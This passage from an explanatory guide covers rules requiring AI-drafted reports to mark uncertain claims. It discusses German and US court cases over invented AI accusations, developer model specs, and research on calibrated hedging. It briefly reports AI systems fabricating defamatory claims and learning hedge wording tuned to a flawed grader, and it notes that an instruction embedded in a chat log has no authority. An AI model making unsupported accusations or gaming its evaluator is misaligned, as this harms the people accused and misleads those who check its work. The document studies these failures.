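After each claim in a text has been checked, a requirement to indicate uncertainty determines what the writer does with the verdict. "Indicate uncertainty where appropriate" is too vague, because two careful writers could follow it and produce very different reports. In 2024, Yona and colleagues tried a more precise one-sentence prompt, asking a model to hedge any answer it was unsure of. But this relies on the model's own uncertainty, so an unfounded accusation that the model repeats every time would stay in the text.

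### Which claims the rule covers

The broadest rule requires a mark on every claim, such as a certainty grade or a source. It is easy to enforce because anyone can see a missing mark. But three of the eight claims in the constructed outage report are well supported, and marking those too makes the doubtful ones harder to spot. A model could also comply by adding "may" to every sentence, which would understate the evidence in the logs.

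A rule that covers only blame claims is shorter and deals with the most serious harm. But it would miss "Rolling back at 14:31 fixed the problem", which contains no blame claim but makes the blame placed on the configuration change look proven.

The better option is to check every claim and mark only those without enough support. Readers will then assume that someone has found support for every unmarked claim, but automatic checkers miss some unsupported ones. If a program suggests the marks, a person should therefore review them and read every claim that assigns blame, whether or not the program flagged it.

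The rule should also list places where a claim is easy to overlook, such as titles, headings and form fields. A heading like "How the fault was hidden" implies deliberate concealment before the reader has seen any evidence.

### What triggers a mark

A claim may need an uncertainty mark because it has no source, a weak source or conflicting sources, or because the model's answers vary when someone repeats the question. The examples in the table are made up.

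| Trigger | Example | What to write | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | Nothing explains why a pump stopped. | "The record does not show why the pump stopped." | The model may know something useful from training. |
| Weak source | A neighbour guesses that the pump was old. | Whose guess it is, if it is worth including at all | Writers will disagree about what counts as weak. |
| Conflicting sources | A gauge reads 40 litres and a note gives 60. | Both figures | One source may be clearly better. |
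| Low consistency | Six of ten answers give 1931 as the opening year. | "Probably 1931", or a date from a reliable source | Repeating the question costs time and misses consistent errors. |

A model can rely on its training for general facts, such as what a database failover is, without finding a definition in the logs. Its training doesn't cover private events, so the rule should require a source in the record for every claim about them.

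Writers will apply "weak" more consistently if the rule defines it. A source could count as weak if its author was guessing, was in no position to know, or was writing about a different case. When sources conflict, reporting both avoids an arbitrary choice but can make a rumour seem as reliable as a measurement. The rule can let writers prefer one source if they state the reason in the text.

Low consistency needs a threshold, and any threshold will misclassify some claims. Suppose the rule requires a mark unless at least nine of ten new answers agree with the claim. If the model would agree 80% of the time in the long run, the chance of getting at least nine agreeing answers is:

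10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

A claim that deserves a mark would go unmarked more than a third of the time. A claim with a long-run rate of 95% would be marked unnecessarily about 9% of the time. More samples would reduce both errors but cost more.

Consistency should be able to add a mark but never remove one, because agreement can't make up for a missing source.

### What form the mark takes

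A hedge such as "may" is short and fits into any sentence, but readers interpret such words differently. Giving the reason as well, as in "The seal may be worn, because it leaks only under pressure", lets readers judge how strong the evidence is, whatever "may" means to them.

A number is worth including when it comes from a count, as in "six of the last eight leaks started at this seal", or from a method tested on similar cases. Percentages look more exact than words, and readers can compare them, but a model's stated confidence changes with how someone asks for it, so "70% likely" may only reflect the prompt.

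"Not established" marks a question as open. This is useful when the reader needs an answer, but it can do harm when nobody has raised the question. If the record contains nothing about drinking, "It is not established that the porter was drunk" is accurate but still makes readers wonder about the porter.

A form can offer three fixed entries for a field that has no answer: "not checked", "checked, nothing found" and "does not apply". Leaving the field empty is the quickest way to abstain, but a reader can't tell which of the three is meant. The supply-chain study also found that models rarely leave fields empty.

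Leaving out a claim protects people from unfounded accusations, but doing it too often would remove useful partial evidence. If a report omitted every possible cause, its readers wouldn't know where to start looking.

If a claim is possible but unproven, the text should hedge it and give a reason. If the reader needs an answer that the record doesn't contain, the text should state that the record doesn't contain it. The text should leave out any accusation that has no support.

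### Where the mark stands

A mark of uncertainty in the same sentence as its claim is more likely to survive when someone copies the sentence into an email or a headline, but it makes the text longer and slower to read. A general notice at the top adds almost no length or reading time and covers errors that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't help readers find them. In 2026, a German court considered whether readers' general awareness of AI errors was enough.

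The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, which are model-written summaries shown above the search results. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests for that name. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher and a related company as known for dubious business practices. Six days later, another overview stated that there were indications of scams.

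Both texts appeared under the label "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI). Symbols beside the sections opened links to related pages, and a menu offered more information about the source. But none of the linked pages connected the two publishers with the dubious companies, as the overviews had. The first source on the list, a law firm's warning about another business, didn't mention either publisher.

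Google made several arguments:

- It was only displaying other people's information automatically, so it should be liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation.
- Sensible users could see from the links that the summary relied on other websites.
- Users knew that they shouldn't trust AI-generated information blindly, and they could check it.
- Negative customer reviews supported some of the statements.
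- The texts no longer appeared, so there was no danger of repetition.

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) rejected these arguments in its *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they presented the results in their own words and structure and, above all, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overviews with those pages but did not, even after the publishers complained. The reviews were mostly about poor service and problems with orders, and didn't describe customers who had subscribed unknowingly.

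On the links, the court held that a speaker is liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it by further research. It compared users of the overviews with people who read only the front page of a newspaper. An overview makes sense by itself, and these two gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check them. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every link.

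PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Google also relied on the AI label and that the court dismissed this argument. The judgment itself addresses the links and users' knowledge that AI makes mistakes, but it doesn't rule separately on the label. The label didn't prevent the injunction, but a notice that warned of errors in the text might have helped Google more.

The decision is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google told reporters it would appeal, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) noted that the ruling was not yet final. Google described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the injunction as in force (*Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*, 2026).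 There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

Another German court took a different view of what users understand. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI overview as a new format for search results, even without a disclaimer from Google. In *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026), The Decoder expects Google to cite this decision in its appeal.

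The Berlin decision may not help Google much, because it was about trade marks. The court had to decide whether Google was using the brand names in its own advertising or other commercial communication. It described the answers as summaries of web pages that did compare the perfumes with imitations. The Munich overviews, by contrast, had invented a connection. Earlier, in 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview but dismissed the case because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land.

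### An American case in which warnings counted

A state court in Georgia gave weight to warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost on 19 May 2025.

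Riehl had seen several general notices. One, displayed below the text box, read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts," according to OpenAI's court filing (available through the legal news service Law360). The terms of use also required users to verify text before publishing it.

ChatGPT had also given more specific warnings. According to the think tank AEI, which quotes the judge's order, ChatGPT told Riehl in the same conversation that it couldn't access the internet or open his link to the complaint, and that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. These warnings are much closer to claim-level marks because they gave Riehl a reason to doubt that particular summary.

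Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that he already knew chatbots invent things and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he admitted he had not believed it. The ABA Journal reports that the judge also found no negligence or actual malice by OpenAI.

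| | Munich | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone who made the search | One journalist, who didn't believe the accusation |
| Warnings | An AI label, source links and an information menu | General notices about errors, and specific warnings in the same chat |
| Fault by the company | Not required for this injunction | The judge found none |
| Result | Interim ban on most of the statements | Claim dismissed |

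The two results are compatible. In the Georgia case, the specific warnings and Riehl's own knowledge also supported the result, so the case doesn't show that a general notice is enough by itself. The Munich court found no warnings in the text of the overviews, so its ruling doesn't mean that warnings never count. Two American suits against Google may add to the law on invented accusations. According to PPC Land, the company Wolf River Electric sued over an invented lawsuit, and the activist Robby Starbuck sued for $15 million.

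A general notice can protect a company in court without showing readers which sentences to doubt. The rule should therefore require writers to mark uncertainty on individual claims, even if they also include a general notice. If a law or an employer requires a notice, as may happen with police reports drafted with AI, the writer has to use the prescribed wording and still mark the individual claims.

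The EU's AI Act did not help the publishers in the Munich case. The court read the Act as providing only a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

### What evidence a blame claim needs

Claims that blame someone need a stricter rule because an unfounded accusation is still harmful when hedged. The second Munich overview referred only to "indications" of scams, and a heading in the first referred to an "alleged" scam. The court still banned the statement about indications as it applied to one of the publishers. It treated the main accusation as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. But the opinion rested mainly on a connection with other companies, and the publishers had denied that connection in a sworn statement.

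The court also required more proof for more damaging claims. Google had to show that the publisher ignored customers and demanded money from people who had already paid. Reviews by unknown users were not enough, and Google had not shown that a person or its model had checked them. The court considered it less damaging to say that the publishers worked with a debt collection company, so the publishers had to disprove that claim, and they failed.

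A writer could try to express this principle as a probability. Let B be the benefit of correctly naming someone, H the harm of wrongly naming someone, and p the probability that the accusation is true. Naming the person does more good than harm on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (B + H)

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a true one is useful, the probability p that the accusation is true has to be above 0.9 to justify making it. Kalai and colleagues applied the same logic when they proposed penalties for wrong answers on benchmarks. The calculation explains why an accusation needs more evidence than a harmless guess, but it's a poor rule for daily use. People will disagree about the benefit B and the harm H, and a model has no reliable way to estimate p for an event inside one company.

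A more practical rule would require separate evidence that the writer can quote for each of the four levels of blame. The text should stop at the last level the evidence supports. Writers shouldn't be allowed to use "may have" or "allegedly" in place of missing evidence.

Attributing the accusation to someone else doesn't solve the problem either. "A colleague suspects that the porter was drunk" may accurately report the colleague's view, but it still spreads the suspicion. The text should include the suspicion only if the colleague saw something relevant, and should then describe what the colleague saw.

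A correction can still link someone to an accusation. After the publishers complained, Google's overview changed and warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. That warning is reasonable if a user has asked about a scam, but in a general description of the publisher it would introduce a suspicion that nobody had raised.

The main argument against a strict rule is that it can hide real misconduct. Evidence of what someone knew is often hard to get, and an early suspicion may lead an investigator to look for it. Writers can reduce this risk by putting suspicions in a separate field for the investigator. If there is an immediate danger, the writer can warn readers without naming a culprit, for example by writing "Close the basement valve before leaving" without saying who left it open.

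### What developers ask of their models

An organisation's rule has to work alongside the instructions developers publish for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists several kinds of mistakes that a model can make even when it has understood its task, such as sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. It names avoiding factual errors and "expressing uncertainty" as ways to reduce the impact of such mistakes. The passage covers false accusations only as one error among many and doesn't set out what evidence an accusation needs.

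The Model Spec also ranks instructions, which affects where to put an organisation's rule. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Suppose an online shop builds a tool that drafts outage reports. If the rule is in the developer's instructions, a user who writes "Just tell me whose fault it was" shouldn't be able to override it. If the rule is in a user's message instead, a later message can replace it.

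Under OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. If a chat log contains the sentence "Put this one on the night shift", the model shouldn't follow it. But a model could ignore that command and still repeat the log's accusations as facts, so the requirement needs a separate line about suspicions. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

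In Anthropic's guidance, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they consider clear rules most suitable when errors would have very serious consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

Accusations seem to meet at least the first two conditions. A false accusation can get someone fired, and models often name a culprit because a prompt or an earlier message suggests one. A fixed rule is harder to justify for ordinary uncertainty, such as an approximate opening date, where a model can usually choose between "about" and "probably" without much risk.

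Askell and Carlsmith also reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", which counts against any rule that rewards hedging for its own sake. They warn that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help even when that isn't in the person's interest, may learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense. A rule of "always hedge" could plausibly have the same effect. The warning is about training, so it may not apply to an instruction in a prompt, but adding the reason for the rule takes only one sentence.

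These passages leave a lot to the model's judgement, including how much doubt calls for a hedge and how serious an error has to be before a firm rule is better. An organisation that wants consistent reports has to settle these points itself.

### A model rule

The following rule is designed for reports based on a record, such as logs or case notes. It is short enough to put in a prompt or a house style, but it is untested.

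1. Check every claim against the record, including claims in titles, summaries and form fields.
2. State a claim flatly only if the record supports it that strongly.
3. If the record supports a claim but leaves other explanations open, write "may" and mention what remains open.
4. If sources conflict, report both. If you prefer one, give the reason.
5. If the record doesn't answer a question that the reader has asked, write "The record does not show this." That is a complete answer.
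6. Write that someone caused harm, broke a duty, or acted carelessly or knowingly only if the record contains evidence for that particular point. Otherwise leave it out, even as a possibility.
7. A question that assumes fault, a field for a culprit, or someone's suspicion is not evidence of fault.
8. Put each indication of uncertainty in the same sentence as the claim. A general notice doesn't replace it.

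An organisation can add a one-sentence explanation at the top: "Readers act on these reports, and a false accusation can harm someone who did nothing wrong." For answers without a record, lines 1 to 3 would need a different test, such as a reliable outside source or agreement among repeated answers. Line 6 should stay as it is.

### The outage report under the rule

The constructed outage report would then read as follows:

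> An engineer deployed a configuration change at 14:02. Checkout errors rose from 0.2% to 11% at 14:09. The change may have caused the outage, but the record does not rule out other causes. A rollback at 14:31 reversed the change, and a database failover finished at 14:36. The error rate had recovered by 14:40, and either event may have ended the outage.

| Original sentence | What changed | Line of the rule |
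|---|---|---|
| "An engineer deployed a configuration change at 14:02." | Nothing | 2 |
| "Checkout errors rose from 0.2% to 11% at 14:09." | Nothing | 2 |
| "The change caused the outage." | "Caused" became "may have caused", with a remark about other causes. | 3 and 8 |
| "The engineer carelessly skipped the required test." | The sentence is gone. | 6 |
| "Rolling back at 14:31 fixed the problem." | The failover appears as another possible explanation. | 3 and 8 |

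The new version has 62 words, compared with 36 in the original, even though it leaves out a whole sentence. Most of the added words describe the failover, which any reader trying to prevent another outage needs to know about.

The chat message "maybe the deploy?" doesn't appear because it adds nothing to the order of events. It is someone's guess about the same change, and quoting it could make one piece of evidence look like two.

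Keeping "an engineer" is reasonable in an internal report, because the deployment log supports the engineer's involvement and an investigator needs to know that a person made the change and can explain it. The mention still carries some risk. The report now describes the change only as a possible cause, but colleagues who know who was on duty may connect the two sentences and blame that person. Customers don't need to know that an engineer was involved, so "We changed a configuration setting at 14:02" would be better in a notice to them.

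The rewritten report doesn't mention tests. Adding "The record does not show whether the engineer ran a test" would be accurate, but it would suggest a failure that the record gives no evidence of. If a manager asks whether the engineer skipped a required test, line 5 applies, and the answer is "The record does not show this. It contains no rule about tests and no test results."

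## Getting models to follow the requirement

A rule that requires uncertainty to be shown is useful only if models follow it. Developers and users have four main ways to make that more likely, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Means | What it takes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request | One sentence in the prompt | How often the model hedges |
| A longer prompt with a scale of hedges | A paragraph in the prompt | Which hedge it picks |
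| Checking and rewriting | Extra work by a model or a person on every text | The finished text |
| Training | Thousands of examples, computing time and access to the model's weights | How the model writes by default |

### Asking the model to show uncertainty

*MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, with and without a request to express uncertainty. For an answer with one claim, its faithfulness score is:

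faithfulness = 1 − |expressed certainty − intrinsic confidence|

The score for a set of questions weights each level of confidence equally. A model that never hedges therefore scores about 0.5, because its intrinsic confidence is lower than its wording implies by between 0 and 1, or about 0.5 on average.

Without a request to show uncertainty, most models scored around 0.5 or lower. The one-sentence request that Yona and colleagues tried in 2024 raised GPT-4o-Mini's average from 0.45 to 0.51 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.41 to 0.53. Three other wordings helped about as much overall, though the best wording varied by model. The models hedged more when asked, but their hedging was only loosely related to their confidence.

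The paper's own method is a longer prompt that tells the model it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a precise sense of its own confidence, and lists 17 hedges with a probability for each, such as 0.92 for "almost certain" and 0.21 for "unlikely". The table gives faithfulness scores on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works that are often obscure. The ranges cover prompts written by two models.

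| Model | Plain request | List of hedges only | List and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The list alone produced about half or more of the improvement in every model, so a house rule should include a scale of hedges, whatever else it tells the model about itself.

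Three graduate students compared answers in 120 cases (40 questions, each put to three models) and preferred those from the longer prompt 83% of the time. The effect on accuracy is less clear. *MetaFaith* reports that accuracy hardly changed, but *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, lists lower accuracy as a drawback of such prompts. Anyone who adopts such a prompt should compare accuracy before and after.

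These scores measure how well the stated certainty matches the model's confidence, not how well it matches a record. For reports based on logs, the closest evidence comes from two instructions covered earlier. Telling models to preserve a source's certainty reduced distortion, but much of it remained. Giving falsely accused agents a rule about evidence more than halved their false confessions.

### Checking and rewriting after generation

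A verifier can flag doubtful claims in the finished text, and a rewriter can then remove them or weaken them by adding a hedge or making them less specific. This avoids relying on the model to get the wording right.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a rewriter that makes claims less specific. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times (100 in the study) and group the answers by meaning.
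2. Start with the most common answer and add the answers closest to it, until the set covers a chosen share of all the answers.
3. Have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the others.
4. Try different shares on questions with known answers, and choose one that keeps the error rate below a set limit.

Take the earlier example of a town library, where five of ten answers gave 1931 as the opening year, three gave 1934 and two gave 1928:

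| Answers in the set | Share covered | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 50% | The library opened in 1931. |
| 1931 and 1934 | 80% | The library opened in the early 1930s. |
| 1931, 1934 and 1928 | 100% | The library opened between 1928 and 1934. |

If the library opened in 1934, the first claim is false and the second is true. The second also contains no "probably" for readers to interpret.

Making an answer one step less specific may not be enough to make it correct. When the researchers asked where Pepi Litman was born, "Kyiv" and a city "in central or eastern Ukraine" were both wrong, and only the version that named no part of the country was right.

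The small model Llama 3 8B scored higher for factuality than GPT-4o on the SimpleQA benchmark when it gave vaguer answers. The grader accepted any answer consistent with the right one, so the comparison favours vague answers. The answers also became steadily less informative as factuality rose. Simply asking a model to make its claims vaguer worked worse, because the model often removed most of the information.

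The limit on errors applies only to questions like those used in step 4. Sampling 100 answers to every question also takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 3,770 finished rewrites to do the rewriting in one step. The model also made claims in biographies more accurate, although none of its training examples were biographies.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the answer and change the hedge. Their program estimates how sure an answer sounds, corrects that figure, looks up hedges that sound about as sure as the corrected figure, and has a language model work them into the answer. The correction is:

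corrected certainty = σ(w × logit(original certainty) + b)

Here logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), and σ is its inverse. The numbers w and b come from questions with known answers. With w = 1 and b = −1.8, for example, an answer that sounds 90% sure has a logit of 2.2. Subtracting 1.8 leaves 0.4, which σ turns into about 60%.

In tests with five open models, the method improved calibration by up to 58% and "faithfulness" by up to 66%. Yeh and colleagues call an answer more faithful the less surprised a reader would be to learn whether it was right, so the 66% isn't comparable with *MetaFaith*'s figure. Both gains are the best results on familiar kinds of questions, and language models judged how sure each hedge sounded.

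The method also needs answers that vary in how confident they sound. If a model states everything flatly, its answers all get much the same correction. In that case it is better to start from token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers, which the program also accepts.

Neither study rewrote reports based on a record, but both kinds of edit would suit some sentences of the constructed outage report. A rewriter could add "may have" to "The change caused the outage" or replace the sentence with "Checkout errors rose seven minutes after the change." The record fully supports the second version, but readers may still infer that the change caused the errors unless the report also mentions other explanations.

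Making an unsupported accusation less specific or adding a hedge does not make it safe. "Someone on the operations team skipped the test" is more likely to be true than a claim about one engineer, but the record contains no more evidence for it, and it puts a whole team under suspicion. Adding "may have" to the original claim still leaves the engineer under suspicion. The verifier therefore has to label whether a claim is possible or has no support at all, so that the rewriter can hedge possible claims and delete unsupported ones.

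### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, as benchmarks without a penalty for errors do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence figure with each answer and changed the reward to:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence.

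| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (c = 1) | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Wrong answer (c = 0) | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 |

A confident error costs far more than a doubtful one. To see why honesty pays best, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only if q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating the true probability. With p = 0.3, stating 0.3 scores 0.09 on average, and stating 0.9 scores −0.27. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also scores higher by giving its best answer.

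Without the correctness term c, the reward would be only −(q − c)², and a model could get the top score of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the term included, a deliberate error still scores 0, but an honest attempt scores p² on average, which is higher. This would not hold for some other penalties. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with p = 0.3 would score about −0.31 on average, which is lower than the 0 for a deliberate error.

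Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to answer with missing evidence, as the writer of an incident report often does. The new tasks in the table are six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | New tasks accuracy | New tasks calibration error |
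|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On new tasks it halved the error, but the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 points. The trained model's confidence figures for incompatible answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%.

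Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training with the new reward did. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

A preliminary round of training on written examples can make a model less accurate. In a version trained on mathematics, it cut the calibration error on new tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect the extra round made the model lose some of its existing knowledge.

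This reward requires known answers, and the true cause of a real outage is often uncertain. A developer could instead train the model on constructed outage records for which the developer chose the cause, including some that don't contain enough evidence to identify it.

### Training models to choose hedges

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to write hedges that match their confidence, a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They asked a model each question ten times and estimated its confidence in each answer from how many of the other answers contradicted it. They then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "possible" for a confidence of 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90. Finally, they trained the model on its own hedged answers.

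The method does not require correct answers. On a single high-end graphics processor, preparing the data took 15 hours and training one model took about two and a half hours.

The training raised OLMo2 13B's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a prompt that asked for uncertainty. The model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 points on PopQA and by 3.3 and 0.4 points on the other two sets.

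Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same model. When OLMo2 13B wasn't asked to express uncertainty, it scored 0.32 on PopQA in *MetaFaith* and 0.52 here. The two studies used different judges and measured confidence differently.

Some of the trained model's answers would confuse readers. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The wording matches the model's low confidence in the name, but "I don't know" would be a clearer answer. On PopQA, 54% of the hedges were "impossible" or "almost impossible", which readers will take as a confident denial. This style would be harmful in an incident report, because "It is unlikely that the engineer skipped the test" introduces an accusation that the model itself considers unlikely.

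Eikema and colleagues point out that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. If the model gives the same false answer ten times, the method trains it to label that answer "certain".

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (June 2026) separate estimating confidence from wording it. They train a model to attach a confidence figure to each sentence, rewarding it for correct answers, good calibration and figures that match its intrinsic confidence. A second language model then turns the figures into hedges that suit the reader and the type of text. An organisation can therefore change its house style without retraining the first model.

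The training also rewards the model for knowing how well it is doing. The model predicts what share of its confidence figures will be close to its intrinsic confidence, and the program compares this prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response has better figures than those in the model's other attempts, the program multiplies the credit for those figures by 1 + Z. Suppose half of a response's figures are close. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 50% and 1.84 if it predicted 90%. Accurate self-assessment therefore adds a modest bonus to responses that are already good.

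Liu and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on ten tasks. They report that the method preserved accuracy and that the bonus improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. On average, people preferred its hedges to those of the strongest earlier method in 96% of comparisons, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Like Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method can't detect consistent errors.

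These results may not carry over to agents that carry out investigations with many steps. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole run. Suppose an agent is right to be 90% sure of each of ten steps. If errors are independent, all ten steps will be correct only 35% of the time. If the errors always occur together, all ten will be correct 90% of the time. The agent's confidence in each step is the same in both cases, so the final report needs its own check.

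### Measuring whether models comply

OpenAI publishes a test of how well its models follow its Model Spec, whose many guidelines include expressing uncertainty. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test's 596 short conversations, which cover 225 specific points. Each conversation comes with a short rubric that explains what counts as compliance.

GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. To validate the rubrics, the researchers wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the grader's results matched those labels. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

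These figures are weak evidence of whether a model hedges properly. A model could score 89% overall and still fail every conversation about hedging. Each point also has fewer than three conversations on average, and even with three, a model that hedges properly only half the time would pass them all one time in eight.

The grader also gets only one response per conversation. It can judge whether a hedge is present and suits the evidence in the conversation, but not whether it matches the model's intrinsic confidence. Measuring that would require repeated answers or access to the model's internals. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the test gives a "low-resolution view", uses simple everyday scenarios and doesn't weight its scores by importance. It also leaves out agents, which OpenAI tests separately.

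An organisation can use the same approach for its own rule, with more cases on uncertainty. Pairs of records that differ in one piece of evidence would be especially useful. For example, one version of the outage record could include a controlled test showing that the configuration change causes the errors, and the other could omit it. A model passes only if it states the cause as fact when the test is included and as uncertain when it is omitted, so a model that always hedges or never hedges fails.

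### How compliance goes wrong

A model can follow the letter of the requirement without helping the reader. Each of these failures has a sign that a checker can look for:

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging everything | "An engineer may have deployed a change at 14:02." | Claims with full support in the record contain hedges. |
| Stock phrases | "It is likely that" before every cause | The same phrase appears on claims with very different evidence. |
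| Hedges unrelated to confidence | A flat answer that changes when someone repeats the question | Well-supported and poorly supported claims contain hedges about equally often. |
| Wording tuned to the grader | "It is almost impossible that" before the model's own answer | The usual grader's scores rise, but those of human readers or a different grader don't. |

Requests and longer prompts can easily make a model overhedge, because they call for doubt and the model may be poor at identifying which claims warrant it. Counting all hedges would make overhedging look like success, so the checker should instead count hedges on claims known to be well supported, such as the three claims in the outage report that come straight from the logs and the graph.

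A fixed scale is meant to produce the same words for the same level of certainty, so repetition alone isn't a fault. But the faithfulness scores used in these studies don't penalise repeated hedges, and Liu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's outputs to a few. They also criticise Faithful Uncertainty Tuning for producing repetitive sentences. If a phrase appears everywhere, readers will probably learn to skip it, as they would a general notice.

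In an example from *MetaFaith*, GPT-4o-Mini was asked to hedge if it was unsure, yet it named A. R. Rahman as the producer of the film *Yuva* without a hedge, although its intrinsic confidence was only 0.40. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that prompts like the longer one can also make a model's hedges less distinct from one another, so a text can seem to grade its confidence more carefully while its wording tells the reader less.

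A model is most likely to learn wording tuned to the grader when it is trained against a flawed score. In another *MetaFaith* example, GPT-4o-Mini was asked who wrote *The New Troy*, and nearly all of its twenty extra answers described the author as uncertain or unknown. The scoring method treated this agreement as full confidence, so it marked the hedged answer as a mismatch. Training on that score could teach a model to stop expressing uncertainty when it lacks the answer. Developers should therefore read a sample of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers before using any score as a reward.

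## Testing whether the requirement helps readers

Even when a model marks every doubtful claim correctly, readers may overlook the marks, misread them or stop trusting the text altogether. The requirement helps readers only if they rely on the well-supported claims and doubt or check the weak ones. Testing this requires giving people the text and recording what they decide.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

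Over-reliance means accepting a wrong claim, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. An experiment that includes both right and wrong claims can measure both errors:

over-reliance = wrong claims accepted / all wrong claims

under-reliance = right claims rejected / all right claims

Suppose a reader sees 40 right claims and 10 wrong ones, rejects 4 of the right ones and accepts 6 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance is 10% and over-reliance is 60%. If hedging every claim raised under-reliance to 40% and lowered over-reliance to 30%, the reader would make 19 mistakes instead of 10, but researchers who measured only over-reliance would conclude that hedging had helped.

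Accepting a claim doesn't prove that the reader relied on the text, because the reader may have believed it already. Some researchers therefore add a comparison group that never sees the AI's answer. Others ask for the reader's own answer first, then show the AI's advice, and count only the cases where the two differ.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

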